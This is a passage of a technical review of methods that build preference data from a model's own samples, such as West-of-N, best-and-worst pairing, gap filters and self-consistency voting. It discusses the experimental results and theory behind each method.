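*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses a similar failure in picking the highest-scored of many answers. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normally distributed, with correct answers scoring higher on average but wrong answers more spread out. Picking from a few samples then improves accuracy, because the difference in averages matters more than the difference in spread. With enough samples, the highest score almost always belongs to a wrong answer. In West-of-N, this would corrupt the chosen response first. Mistakes there are harmful, since *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that over-optimisation of a reward model comes mainly from its errors on high-reward responses.

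### The accuracy theorem

Pace and colleagues also prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on normal distributions. Let $P^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$ be the true preference, for instance the share of people who would prefer $y_1$. Suppose the base model's error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible pair:

$$\big|P_\theta(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)-P^*(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\big|\le\varepsilon.$$

Then the probability that the best-and-worst pair is correctly labelled satisfies

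$$\lim_{N\to\infty}P^*(y_{\text{best}}\succ y_{\text{worst}}\mid x)\ge 1-2\varepsilon.$$

The proof uses the error bound twice. For any pool, the bound gives

$$P^*(y_{\text{best}}\succ y_{\text{worst}}\mid x)\ge P_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\succ y_{\text{worst}}\mid x)-\varepsilon.$$

Now take any pair $(y,y')$ that the policy is able to write. As $N$ grows, the pool eventually contains it. The selected pair has the highest $P_\theta$ in the pool, so in the limit

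$$P_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\succ y_{\text{worst}}\mid x)\ge P_\theta(y\succ y'\mid x)\ge P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)-\varepsilon.$$

The two lines imply that the limit is at least $P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)-2\varepsilon$ for every such pair. If some pair has a true preference of 1, or there are pairs with true preferences arbitrarily close to 1, the limit is at least $1-2\varepsilon$, which completes the proof.

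Pace and colleagues left the limit out of the first version of the paper, published in January 2024. Without it, the theorem would give a pool of two responses the same guarantee as a pool of 64, even though a pool of two may not contain a clear pair.

The uniform error bound is a very strong assumption. The guarantee is better than chance only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25, and a base model that accurate would never misorder any pair on which at least 75% of people agree. Pace and colleagues report that their pointwise base model for summaries misordered 22% of the test pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. One annotator's confidence is not the same as agreement among many people, but very likely at least 75% of people would agree on some of those pairs. The pairwise model that did the labelling was more accurate overall, but not by enough to make such a bound plausible.

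A bound on the average error would be easier to meet, but it would not be enough for the proof. West-of-N selects pairs with a high $P_\theta$, so it will pick pairs that the base model overrates, even if they are rare.

The assumption that some response is preferred to another with certainty is fairly harmless, because a policy gives some tiny probability to gibberish, and nearly everyone prefers a sensible summary to gibberish. But 64 samples may well contain no gibberish, and a reward model would learn very little from such a pair anyway. If the clearest preference available has probability $p$ instead of 1, the same proof gives a limit of at least $p-2\varepsilon$.

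The first line of the proof is more useful in practice than the theorem because it holds for any $N$. If the base model is 97% confident in a pair and its error on that pair is at most 0.1, the label is right with probability at least 87%. This also supports using the confidence filter, which raises the model's confidence in the pairs that remain but can't lower its error on them.

### The experiments

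Pace and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The first, TL;DR, contains human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The second, from Anthropic, contains human comparisons of assistant responses, with helpfulness and harmlessness treated separately. For these two, they used T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model from 2020, as both the policy and the reward model. For the third, UltraFeedback, they used Gemma 2B, a small model from 2024.

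The base model was trained on half the labelled pairs in each dataset. The policy then generated 64 responses to each prompt in the other half, so the new pairs can be compared with the human pairs they replaced. The table gives each pointwise reward model's accuracy, in percent, on held-out human comparisons.

| Training data | TL;DR | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human pairs | 70.9 | 65.5 | 70.2 |
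| Half the human pairs + RLAIF pairs | 71.1 | 66.1 | 69.9 |
| All the human pairs | 71.6 | 66.1 | 72.3 |
| Half the human pairs + West-of-N pairs | 72.5 | 66.7 | 72.3 |

On TL;DR, West-of-N added 1.6 points, compared with 0.7 from adding the other half of the human data. West-of-N also improved the reward model's performance with Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback.

Accuracy on old comparisons is only a proxy for usefulness, so Pace and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 summaries and measured how often that pick beat a single summary from the starting policy. A separate preference model, trained on the held-back human data, favoured the pick 85.2% of the time for the base reward model, 89.7% for the one trained on all the human pairs and 90.4% for the one trained with West-of-N. With GPT-4 as the judge, the rates were 72.8%, 73.7% and 75.0%.

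After reinforcement learning, the differences were smaller when judged by GPT-4. The policy trained with the base reward model beat the starting policy 69.2% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the West-of-N policy. With about 1,000 prompts, each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so this difference alone is weak evidence of an improvement. When judged by the separate preference model, the win rate rose more, from 82.2% to 85.1%. The West-of-N policy also did better than the policies trained with all the human pairs or with RLAIF in direct comparisons judged by GPT-4.

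These tests give reasonably good support for the claim that West-of-N matches an equal amount of human data, but the evidence that it can do better comes mostly from TL;DR. On both dialogue sets, GPT-4 slightly preferred the picks of the reward model trained on all the human data, by 81.6% to 80.9% for helpfulness and 82.7% to 81.8% for harmlessness.

The comparison also changes the responses, not just the source of the labels. The human pairs mostly contain responses that the policy would be very unlikely to write, while the West-of-N pairs contain the policy's own samples. Pace and colleagues suggest that this is why the human pairs helped less on TL;DR. Human labels on the policy's samples might have done better than either set of pairs.

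Some of the gain may come from using a pairwise model to label the new pairs. That model was 72.5% accurate on TL;DR, 66.9% on helpfulness and 71.4% on harmlessness. The new pointwise model scored 72.5%, 66.7% and 72.3%, so it was more accurate than the pairwise model only on harmlessness. Much of its improvement over the pointwise base model could come from learning to match the pairwise model's judgments. The method still helped when a pointwise model labelled the pairs, but by less.

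Better base models gave larger gains, broadly as the theorem suggests. West-of-N added only 0.8 points to a TL;DR model that started at 60.3% after training on pairs made by RLCD, which prompts for one good and one bad response. It added 1.2 points on helpfulness, starting from 65.5%, and 2.1 points on harmlessness, starting from 70.2%.

A second round gave mixed results. The policy trained with reinforcement learning generated new responses, and the West-of-N reward model served as the base model. Accuracy on human comparisons fell from 72.5% to 71.5%, but the win rate of the best-of-64 picks, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 75.0% to 80.8%. Pace and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the two tests, since the human comparisons use other models' summaries and the picks come from a policy. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the win rate rose much less when judged by the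 separate preference model, from 90.4% to 91.2%.

### Why two samples were not enough

Pace and colleagues tested whether the selection mattered by varying how they built the new pairs on TL;DR. The last column gives the win rate of the best-of-64 picks, measured with the separate preference model.

| Pairs added to half the human data | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
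| Two random samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best of 64 against a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best of 64 against the worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labelling two random samples made the reward model slightly worse. As $N$ grew, performance improved and the labels agreed with GPT-4 more often. At large $N$, GPT-4 agreed with the new labels more often than with the human labels annotators were most confident about.

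Label noise alone doesn't explain the result for best against random. In the normal example, a labeller would order that pair correctly about 91% of the time, compared with 75% for two random samples. Yet the reward model's accuracy was lower. It was better at picking summaries, so the pairs were of some use. Perhaps it learned to tell excellent summaries from ordinary ones but learned little about poor ones, which the human test pairs also include.

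The first three accuracies differ by gaps of only 0.7 points, and none of the four results has an error range. Pace and colleagues also list the base model's win rate as 85.2% in one place and 86.1% in another. The advantage of pairing the best sample with the worst is large enough to take seriously, but pairing two random samples may just fail to help rather than do harm.

In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained on all of its own labels ends up where it started, because the labels only repeat its existing judgements. They therefore kept ordinary pairs but dropped every label with a confidence below 80%. They trained Llama-3-8B on 43,750 labelled pairs, then had it label the rest of a large public collection over three rounds. Its accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 68.8% to 84.2%,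 compared with 86.2% when trained on the true labels for the whole collection.

So self-training on ordinary pairs can work if a filter removes those with doubtful labels. He and colleagues took their pairs from eight datasets, and two responses from different models probably differ more than two samples from one policy, so more of the labels would be confident enough to keep. When a policy seldom produces clear pairs by chance, West-of-N creates them by taking the best and worst of many samples.

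A newer experiment supports the weaker reading of the two-sample result. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) started with 1,000 labelled pairs and expanded the data eightfold with new responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each reward model by having a stronger reward model rate its best-of-16 picks. The score on TL;DR rose from 0.69 to only 0.75 when the reward model ranked the new pairs itself, but to 1.23 when a well-trained outside reward model ranked them.

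### What the filters add

Filtering the best-and-worst pairs improved results further on TL;DR. The confidence filter raised both the reward model's accuracy and the quality of its best-of-64 picks. The likelihood filter helped accuracy less but also improved the picks, which supports the view that a reward model should learn from text its policy is likely to write.

Pace and colleagues contrast their result with a 2020 finding by Stiennon and colleagues that keeping only the confident human labels made a reward model worse. The filtered human dataset was smaller, which may explain some of the harm. A human label on a close pair also contains information that no model has supplied, whereas the base model's label on such a pair is mostly a guess.

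Pairs with close scores are valuable when the labels are good. *PILAF* (2025) shows that, under the Bradley-Terry formula, the information in a comparison is proportional to $\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)$ for a true score gap $d$, other things being equal. This product is 0.25 for a gap of 0 and 0.045 for a gap of 3. A best-and-worst pair is therefore more likely to be labeled correctly but provides less information.

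The experiments in *PILAF* fit this trade-off. A Llama-3.1-8B policy generated eight responses per prompt and picked the best and worst by its own DPO reward, $\beta\Delta_\pi(y)$. A strong outside reward model then labelled which of the two was better. The trained policy's average reward was −10.13, hardly better than the −10.16 from random pairs labelled by the same reward model. Picking extremes seems to add little when the outside labeller is reliable, which suggests that West-of-N works mainly by compensating for an unreliable labeller.

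Most later self-training methods for reward models still include some test of reliability. *GRAM-R²* (2025) keeps the 500,000 pairs with the most confident labels. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses a reward model's earlier labels when making new ones, and *PerSPL* (2026) relabels its data after every round and restarts the reward model from random weights.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) argues that self-training mainly strengthens abilities a reward model already has. Self-training may not correct the model on new kinds of responses that appear as the policy changes, and keeping only the labels the model is confident in can remove exactly those examples. West-of-N has the same limitation because the old model produces every new label.

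### Whether RLAIF is on-policy but noisy

In principle, Pace and colleagues are right to call RLAIF on-policy but noisy, and to rate West-of-N as low in noise.

However, their RLAIF baseline doesn't test that description, because the policy neither wrote the responses nor judged them. The response pairs came from the human-feedback datasets, which they describe as off-policy, and they prompted PaLM 2 Bison, a general Google model, to compare the two responses in each pair.

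The RLAIF and West-of-N rows differ in at least three ways. West-of-N used the policy's own responses, drew 64 per prompt, and used a labeller trained on human comparisons from the same dataset as the test. That training gives West-of-N an advantage in predicting held-out human labels, regardless of the quality of its pairs. Because of these differences, the gap between 71.1% and 72.5% on TL;DR can't be attributed to noise in the AI labels.

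Comparing two random samples with the best and worst of 64 is much cleaner, because the responses come from the same policy in both cases and only the selection changes. It gives good evidence that selection helps a trained preference model to label. It also complicates the case against RLAIF, because PaLM 2's labels on off-policy pairs gave 71.1%, while the base model's labels on two on-policy samples gave 70.2%. PaLM 2 could add judgements that the base model lacked, and this may have mattered more than which policy produced the responses.

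West-of-N can also start from AI labels. A TL;DR reward model trained only on PaLM 2's labels was 68.6% accurate, and adding West-of-N pairs raised this to 69.9%. Pace and colleagues write that this fully synthetic procedure performs about as well as starting from human labels. GPT-4's judgments of the best-of-64 picks support this, with win rates of 74.8% for the synthetic procedure and 75.0% for the one that starts from human labels. But under a preference model trained on human data, the win rates are 86.2% and 90.4%, and the synthetic procedure is also 2.6 points less accurate on human comparisons. Selecting extremes improved the labels in both cases, but it didn't make up for a base model trained on AI labels instead of human ones.

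## How many samples to draw, and which two to keep

West-of-N trained a reward model, which kept improving as the pool grew to 64 responses per prompt. When DPO trains the policy directly on pairs of the best and worst responses, enlarging the pool can stop helping much sooner. Five samples per prompt is a common choice, and *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier work in which five were enough for significant gains.

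### From five samples to 400

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested larger pools on four models from 2023 and 2024. For both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, they used a base model that they fine-tuned on example conversations and the developer's own instruction-tuned model. Each model answered UltraFeedback prompts, and a separate reward model scored the responses. They then used DPO to train each model on its highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt. The results are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

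Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained most from the first few samples, rising from 23.75% to 31.86% with two samples per prompt and 45.23% with five. It reached 46.88% with 20 samples, but only 42.98% with 60, 43.11% with 200 and 42.01% with 400. The other three models didn't improve steadily with more samples either.

Ordinary label noise is an unlikely cause of the decline. In the earlier example, half the variance of the labeller's scores was error. If two scores in that example are $k$ standard deviations apart, the labeller's order is correct with probability $\Phi(k/\sqrt2)$, which is 76% for $k=1$, 92% for $k=2$ and 99.8% for $k=4$. The best and worst of 200 samples are about 5.5 standard deviations apart on average, so almost none of those pairs are mislabelled and a larger pool would barely reduce the errors.

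### Seven points on the reward distribution

To find a better pair, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their rewards. They kept seven responses: the lowest-scored, the highest-scored, and those closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. Seven responses make 21 possible pairs, and in each pair the higher-scored response was the chosen one. They trained each of the four models on each kind of pair, which gave 84 policies.

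In most cases, the best pairs had a chosen response near $\mu+2\sigma$ and a rejected one near $\mu-2\sigma$. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 48.18% with these pairs, but only 34.63% when $\mu+2\sigma$ was paired with $\mu+\sigma$. No kind of pair left a model worse than before training.

Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on the same Llama model with 400 samples per prompt. The table gives the win rates in percent.

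| Rejected response | Chosen: highest-scored | Chosen: near $\mu+2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scored | 42.01 | 39.35 |
| Near $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.09 | 50.71 |
| Near $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.27 | 48.41 |
| Near $\mu$ | 48.21 | 46.79 |
| Near $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.32 | 35.15 |
| Near $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.42 | – |

They recommend rejecting a response near $\mu-2\sigma$. These figures support a looser rule of avoiding both the lowest-scored response and any above-average one. When the highest-scored response is the chosen one, rejecting a response at $\mu$ instead of $\mu-2\sigma$ lowers the AlpacaEval score by less than a point, which is too little to measure reliably with 805 questions. Rejecting the lowest-scored response instead of one at $\mu-2\sigma$ lowers it by seven points.

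The paper's practical recipe also suggests that the rejected response's exact position in the reward distribution matters little. The recipe rejects the lowest-scored of five samples, as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, and chooses the highest-scored of all $n$ samples. But if rewards are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and reaching two would take about 27 samples. Even so, all four models improved as $n$ rose from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200.

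The gains are small for the amount of sampling. Going from five samples to 400, with a rejected response near $\mu-2\sigma$, raised the Llama model from 45.2% to 49.1%. An earlier team reported 48.2% for the same model with the ordinary five-sample recipe. A developer can avoid some of the sampling by varying the number of samples per prompt, as *BEACON* (2025) does. It starts with three and draws up to 16, and it tends to need fewer in later iterations.

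### Why the worst response teaches little

Xiao and colleagues point out that the expected gap between the highest and lowest rewards grows with the number of samples $n$, roughly as $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. They argue that the DPO loss flattens at large gaps, so the model learns little from such a pair.

The DPO loss depends on the policy's own margin, not on the reward model's scores, so an extreme pair starts with the same weight as any other. But a terrible response is probably easy to tell from an excellent one, so the margin should grow quickly and the weight should shrink. The training curves fit this explanation. Of the six kinds of pair that Xiao and colleagues tracked, the best-and-worst pairs reached the lowest loss but did not produce the best policy.

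Very bad responses are also rare. The chance that a new sample scores below the lowest of $n$ earlier ones is $1/(n+1)$, which is one in six for five samples and one in 201 for 200. Teaching the policy to avoid something it writes once in 200 attempts hardly changes its usual output, whereas making an equally rare but excellent response more common could change it a lot.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives theoretical support for this asymmetry. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_c$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_r$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

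$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and rejected responses drawn from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_c$, so the policy learns to write like the chosen responses. In the accompanying experiments, better chosen responses consistently improved the policy, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. That matches the middle of the table above, where results barely change, but not the seven-point drop for the lowest-scored response. The drop may occur because the formula describes an ideal optimum, while a finite set of extreme pairs contains almost none of the middling responses the policy usually writes.

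### When more attempts let in more errors

A larger pool causes a different problem when the labeller can only pass or fail a response. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies mathematics questions with known answers, where a program passes any solution whose final answer matches. The usual method samples $N$ solutions to each question and pairs one that passes with one that fails. A question yields a pair only if its pool contains both, so drawing more samples adds pairs from harder questions that the policy rarely solves.

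Suppose the policy solves a question with probability $\alpha$, and the checker passes every correct solution and a share $\varepsilon$ of the wrong ones. The share of passed solutions that are wrong is then

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}.$$

On a hard question with $\alpha=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, 100 out of 10,000 solutions are correct and pass, while 495 are wrong and pass, so 83% of the passing solutions are wrong. This share is the same for any $N$, but the chance that at least one solution passes rises from 11.5% with two samples to 62.5% with 16.

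On an easier question with $\alpha=0.5$, fewer than 5% of the solutions the checker passes are wrong, and two samples give a pair half the time. If a training set has equal numbers of the two kinds of question, the share of pairs with a wrong chosen solution rises from 19% with two samples to 35% with 16. The share rises because more of the pairs come from harder questions, where a pass is weak evidence that a solution is correct, and not because the checker gets worse.

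Rao and colleagues tested this by having Qwen3-8B write up to eight solutions per question. Three mathematicians then judged 300 solutions that the checker had passed, 100 from each group of questions. They rejected 28% where the first two attempts had given a pair, 35% where it took three or four attempts, and 49% where it took five to eight. The rise from 28% to 49% is well beyond sampling error. Some of the rejected solutions probably reached correct answers through faulty reasoning. The rejection rates of two model judges also rose but were much lower, going from 12% to 24% for one and from 7% to 13% for the other.

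An alternative method, PACE, starts with only two samples. If one passes and one fails, they form a pair, and if both pass, PACE drops the question. If both fail, PACE gives the policy a failed attempt and the known answer, and the policy writes a corrected solution. PACE then removes the final answer and has the policy work it out again from the remaining reasoning. If the answer still matches, the corrected solution becomes the chosen response and a failed attempt becomes the rejected one.

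The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, after four iterations of DPO.

| Model | Before training | $N=2$ | $N=4$ | $N=8$ | $N=16$ | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 20.6 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.5 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

More samples slightly hurt the Llama model and slightly helped Qwen3-4B. Two samples gave each model more than half of its best gain. PACE's main advantage is speed, since sampling 16 solutions took about five times as long per question on Qwen3-4B. On Llama, the correction step added only 0.5 points to plain sampling with $N=2$, which is within the spread between runs.

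It is less clear that the extra false passes do much damage. When Rao and colleagues trained the Llama model on 5,000 pairs each time, accuracy was 21.3% with two or four samples and 21.4% with eight or 16. Accuracy therefore did not fall with 16 samples, although they describe that version as falling back in this test. In one set of runs on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy rose steadily from 33.7% with two samples to 36.3% with 16, compared with 34.1% for PACE.

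They also argue that a large pool is risky even with a perfect checker. To learn a solution that turns up only once in $N$ attempts, the policy has to move away from the reference model by an amount that grows with $\log N$. The measured divergence rose from 0.0031 with two samples to 0.0071 with 16. However, 16 samples also gave about three times as many training pairs, and the extra training could explain at least part of the rise.

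In a harsher test, Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the known answers with "0". With 16 samples, the Llama model found a solution matching the false answer 28.1% of the time, compared with 4.3% with two samples and 4.9% with PACE.

Accuracy did not follow the same order. With 16 samples it rose from 19.5% after the first iteration to 20.8% after the third, then fell to 19.1%. PACE rose from 18.3% to 20.4%. With two samples accuracy fell from 20.0% to 12.7%, so the setting that matched the fewest false answers ended with by far the worst policy. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of usable pairs, but false answers had only reduced the number of pairs from 4,221 to 3,722, which seems too small a change to explain it. The test is good evidence that a larger pool finds more false answers, but it does little to show that a larger pool produces a worse policy.

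### Requiring a minimum gap

A developer can also guard against wrong labels by dropping every pair whose scores are too close. The Chinese company 01.AI did this for Yi-Lightning, its flagship model of October 2024. According to *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), the company sampled several responses per prompt at varying temperatures (degrees of randomness) and paired the highest- and lowest-scored. It kept only pairs with a large enough gap in reward, to limit the effect of the reward model's errors. It applied a similar rule to the human-scored pairs that trained the reward model. It then ran two iterations of online DPO, with 16 samples per prompt.

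The report doesn't include the size of the gap or a comparison without the filter, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the filter helped. In the example with half the score variance due to error, a minimum gap of two standard deviations would leave only labels with at least a 92% chance of being right. It would also remove prompts whose responses all score about the same. But like West-of-N's confidence filter, it is much less effective at preventing wrong labels where most of the spread in scores is error.

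Xiao and colleagues got poor results from close pairs, which supports setting a minimum gap. But in the close pairs for which they give exact scores, the rejected response was well above average, so training against good responses may have caused part of the harm. Their results also suggest a maximum gap. Earlier studies disagree about how large the gap should be. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* lists two that favour larger gaps and two, including Xiao and colleagues', that favour moderate ones.

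### Choosing pairs before labelling them

The methods so far score every sample and then pick two. If labels are expensive, a developer may want to choose pairs before labelling them, which is called active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares one such method with random choice in online DPO. The method first picks the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, as measured by the average log-probability of its responses. Among those, it picks the pairs with the largest gap in the policy's own DPO reward, $\beta\Delta_\pi(y)$.

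Oh and colleagues trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to three versions of GPT-5. With a strong reward model as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B won about 50–60% of comparisons with its starting version under both active selection and random choice, and the difference between the two methods was not significant. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection did worse than random choice. Active selection also took about 20 times as long per round of labelling and training.

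Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern policy's own samples are so informative that random pairs are good enough. The selection rule may also be weak, because the policy's DPO reward is 0 for every response at the start of training and cannot rank the pairs. In the *PILAF* experiment, picking extremes by the same reward hardly beat picking random pairs, which also suggests that the rule is weak. In both cases the policy picks the pairs and another model labels them, so the results aren't evidence against picking extremes by a reward model's scores.

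Active selection did help Gemma-2B, an older model, avoid collapse. In harmlessness training with a safety-specific judge, random selection lowered the model's average score on seven standard benchmarks by 9.55 points. Some of these runs failed badly and others did not, with a standard deviation of 15.90 points between runs. With active selection, the average barely changed (+0.06).

Win rates can hide such failures. With the weak reward model as the judge, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons even though their benchmark accuracy fell by over 10 points. Oh and colleagues tested only one active selection method, so a method that selects varied pairs might do better.

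### When the policy's own samples are not the best source

If a policy's best response is still poor, drawing more samples may not help much. This could explain why, in experiments by Sun and colleagues, Zephyr-7B at first gained more from other models' responses than from its own, while Llama-3-8B did the opposite. They propose two stages, with variety mattering most in the first and quality in the second.

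Each model was trained for two rounds, using every combination of on-policy pairs (built from the model's own samples) and off-policy pairs. Llama-3 did best with on-policy pairs in both rounds, reaching a win rate of 44.52%. Zephyr did best with off-policy pairs in the first round and on-policy pairs in the second, reaching 33.28%, compared with 19.16% for on-policy pairs in both rounds.

Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on responses sampled from Llama-3, to separate the effect of variety from the effect of who wrote the responses. Like the UltraFeedback responses, these were off-policy for Zephyr, but they were better and less varied. The table gives Zephyr's gains in percentage points. For all the second-round results, the first round of training used the UltraFeedback responses.

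| Source of responses | Gain in first round | Gain in second round |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (varied, lower quality) | 12.65 | 3.00 |
| Llama-3 (less varied, higher quality) | 5.41 | 8.55 |
| Zephyr itself | 5.58 | 12.51 |

Like Zephyr's own responses, the Llama-3 responses produced a smaller gain than UltraFeedback in the first round and a larger one in the second. This is fairly good evidence that being on-policy is not what matters most at the start. It is weaker evidence that variety itself matters, because less varied responses are also likely to be closer in quality, which makes wrong labels more common. Sun and colleagues ran this test only on Zephyr.

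They also propose a test that uses little compute to tell which stage a policy is in. For each prompt, the labeller compares each of two responses from the policy with each of two off-policy responses. If the policy's responses win more than half of these comparisons across the dataset, its own samples should be the better training data. Before training, the policy's share of wins was 0.62 for Llama-3, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2. After a round of training on off-policy pairs, Zephyr's share rose to 0.66.

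Counting two further small models, the rule picked the better source from 14 of 15 starting points, although in several cases the two sources differed by less than one point. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own samples. The share was 0.58, but training next on off-policy pairs added 8.52 points, while training on its own samples added 5.46. The rule also failed badly in one case when Sun and colleagues replaced DPO with another loss, SLiC-HF. After a round on off-policy pairs, Llama-3 had a share of 0.66, but training on its own samples cut its win rate from 28.88% to 12.66%.

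## Self-consistency preference optimisation: the samples vote on the answer

When a problem has a definite final answer, a policy can label its own solutions without judging them. It solves the problem several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Researchers had already used this vote, called self-consistency, to choose a model's final answer. *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used it to build preference pairs.

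The method is based on the assumption that different mistakes tend to lead to different answers. There are many ways to get a sum wrong, so an answer reached by several solutions is more likely to be right than an answer reached by only one.

### From eight samples to a weighted pair

For each problem $x$, the policy writes $k$ solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The vote count $V(y)$ is the number of solutions that share the answer of solution $y$. The chosen response $y_c$ is a random solution from the group with the most votes, and the rejected response $y_r$ is a random solution from the group with the fewest. The method drops the problem if the winning answer has fewer votes than a threshold.

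Suppose that five of eight solutions give 18, two give 20 and one gives 24. A solution ending in 18 is chosen and the one ending in 24 is rejected. The pair then gets a weight equal to the vote margin as a share of all votes:

$$w(x)=\frac{V(y_c)-V(y_r)}{k}=\frac{5-1}{8}=0.5.$$

The loss multiplies two terms by this weight:

$$\mathcal{L}=-w(x)\left[\log\sigma(m)+\frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\right].$$

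The first term is the DPO loss with its usual margin $m$, using the policy at the start of the iteration as the reference model. The second term directly raises the probability of the chosen response, averaged over its $|y_c|$ tokens, much like the term that kept Qian's essays from shrinking. A 7–1 split would have a weight of 0.75. If all eight solutions agree, none can serve as the rejected response, so Prasad and colleagues sample eight more at a higher temperature to find one with a different answer.

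If the right answer is 24, the label is flipped. If it is 20, both responses are wrong and the pair has no correct order, but training still makes 18 more likely. A count of flipped labels therefore misses some of the harm a wrong vote can do.

The policy also writes new problems modelled on existing ones. It doesn't need to supply their answers, and the vote threshold removes many of the unanswerable problems.

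### What the vote gained

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The table gives the percentage accuracy of a single answer after two iterations.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Outside reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| Vote, imitating the winning solutions only | 56.7 | 17.0 |
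| Vote, preference pairs | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Known answers | 64.3 | 20.3 |
| Known answers, plus votes on new problems | 66.6 | 20.5 |

Labelling by vote worked nearly as well as labelling with the known answers. A single answer from the trained model was also more accurate than an eight-sample vote by the starting model, which scored 18.2% on MATH and either 51.8% or 58.8% on GSM8K (the paper lists both), so the policy learned to do more than reproduce its old votes. Prasad and colleagues still used known answers to about 800 held-out problems per dataset to choose the vote threshold and the best checkpoint.

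On ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B rose from 11.6% to 18.1%, just above the 70B version's 17.2%. However, the 8B model had trained on the test puzzles, without their solutions, and the 70B model had not. Most of the gain came from easy puzzles, on which accuracy rose from 40.0% to 58.2%. On hard puzzles it rose from 0.4% to 2.5%.

Weighting by vote margin helped modestly. With equal weights, accuracy after one iteration was 2.5 points lower on GSM8K and 1.4 lower on MATH. After two iterations, the differences were about a point.

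The threshold mattered more, as this comparison on MATH after one iteration shows. The third column gives how much more often the chosen response was correct than the rejected one.

| Minimum vote share | Pairs | Accuracy gap within pairs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 points | 15.4% |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 points | 16.3% |
| 50% | 1,800 | 57 points | 17.4% |
| 70% | 700 | 68 points | 14.8% |

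A gap of 57 points means at least 57% of the pairs rank a correct response above a wrong one, and at most 21.5% do the reverse. The strictest threshold gave the cleanest pairs but almost no improvement over the starting model, probably because so few pairs were left.

### How closely votes track correctness

Prasad and colleagues measured the link between votes and correctness with Somers' D, a rank correlation that is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the two rankings always agree. They used only the most and least common answers to each test problem, and found values of 0.80 on GSM8K, 0.68 on MATH and 0.92 on ZebraLogic. Leaving out the answers in between probably raised these figures.

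They suggest that the correlation is lowest for MATH because the problems are hard. But the model did even worse on ZebraLogic, where the correlation was highest. The number of possible wrong answers may matter more. A ZebraLogic answer is a whole table, and two faulty attempts seldom produce the same one, so even two matching solutions are good evidence that the answer is right.

The vote was much less informative when the pool of samples was small, and with two samples it can only tie. On GSM8K, Somers' D was 0.39 with two samples, 0.65 with four, 0.80 with eight and 0.89 with 16.

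### Voting compared with judging

In RLAIF, the policy can also label its own responses, but it has to recognise the better one. A vote only requires the policy to solve the problem correctly more often than it makes any particular mistake. The vote also combines evidence from many attempts, while a judge usually compares two. Prasad and colleagues chose the vote because earlier work had found that models were poor at checking their own solutions to hard problems.

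"Self-Consistency Preference Optimization" did not train a self-judging version for comparison, but it did test an outside reward model, ArmoRM. On all three datasets, ArmoRM ranked a wrong answer above a correct one more often than the vote did. The vote tied more often, but tied pairs have a weight of zero, so they did not affect training. On ZebraLogic, which was unlike ArmoRM's training data, training on ArmoRM's labels lowered puzzle accuracy from 11.6% to 11.3%.

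A judge, however, can sometimes find the flaw in a solution that most of the samples share, which counting answers cannot do.

### When the most common answer is wrong

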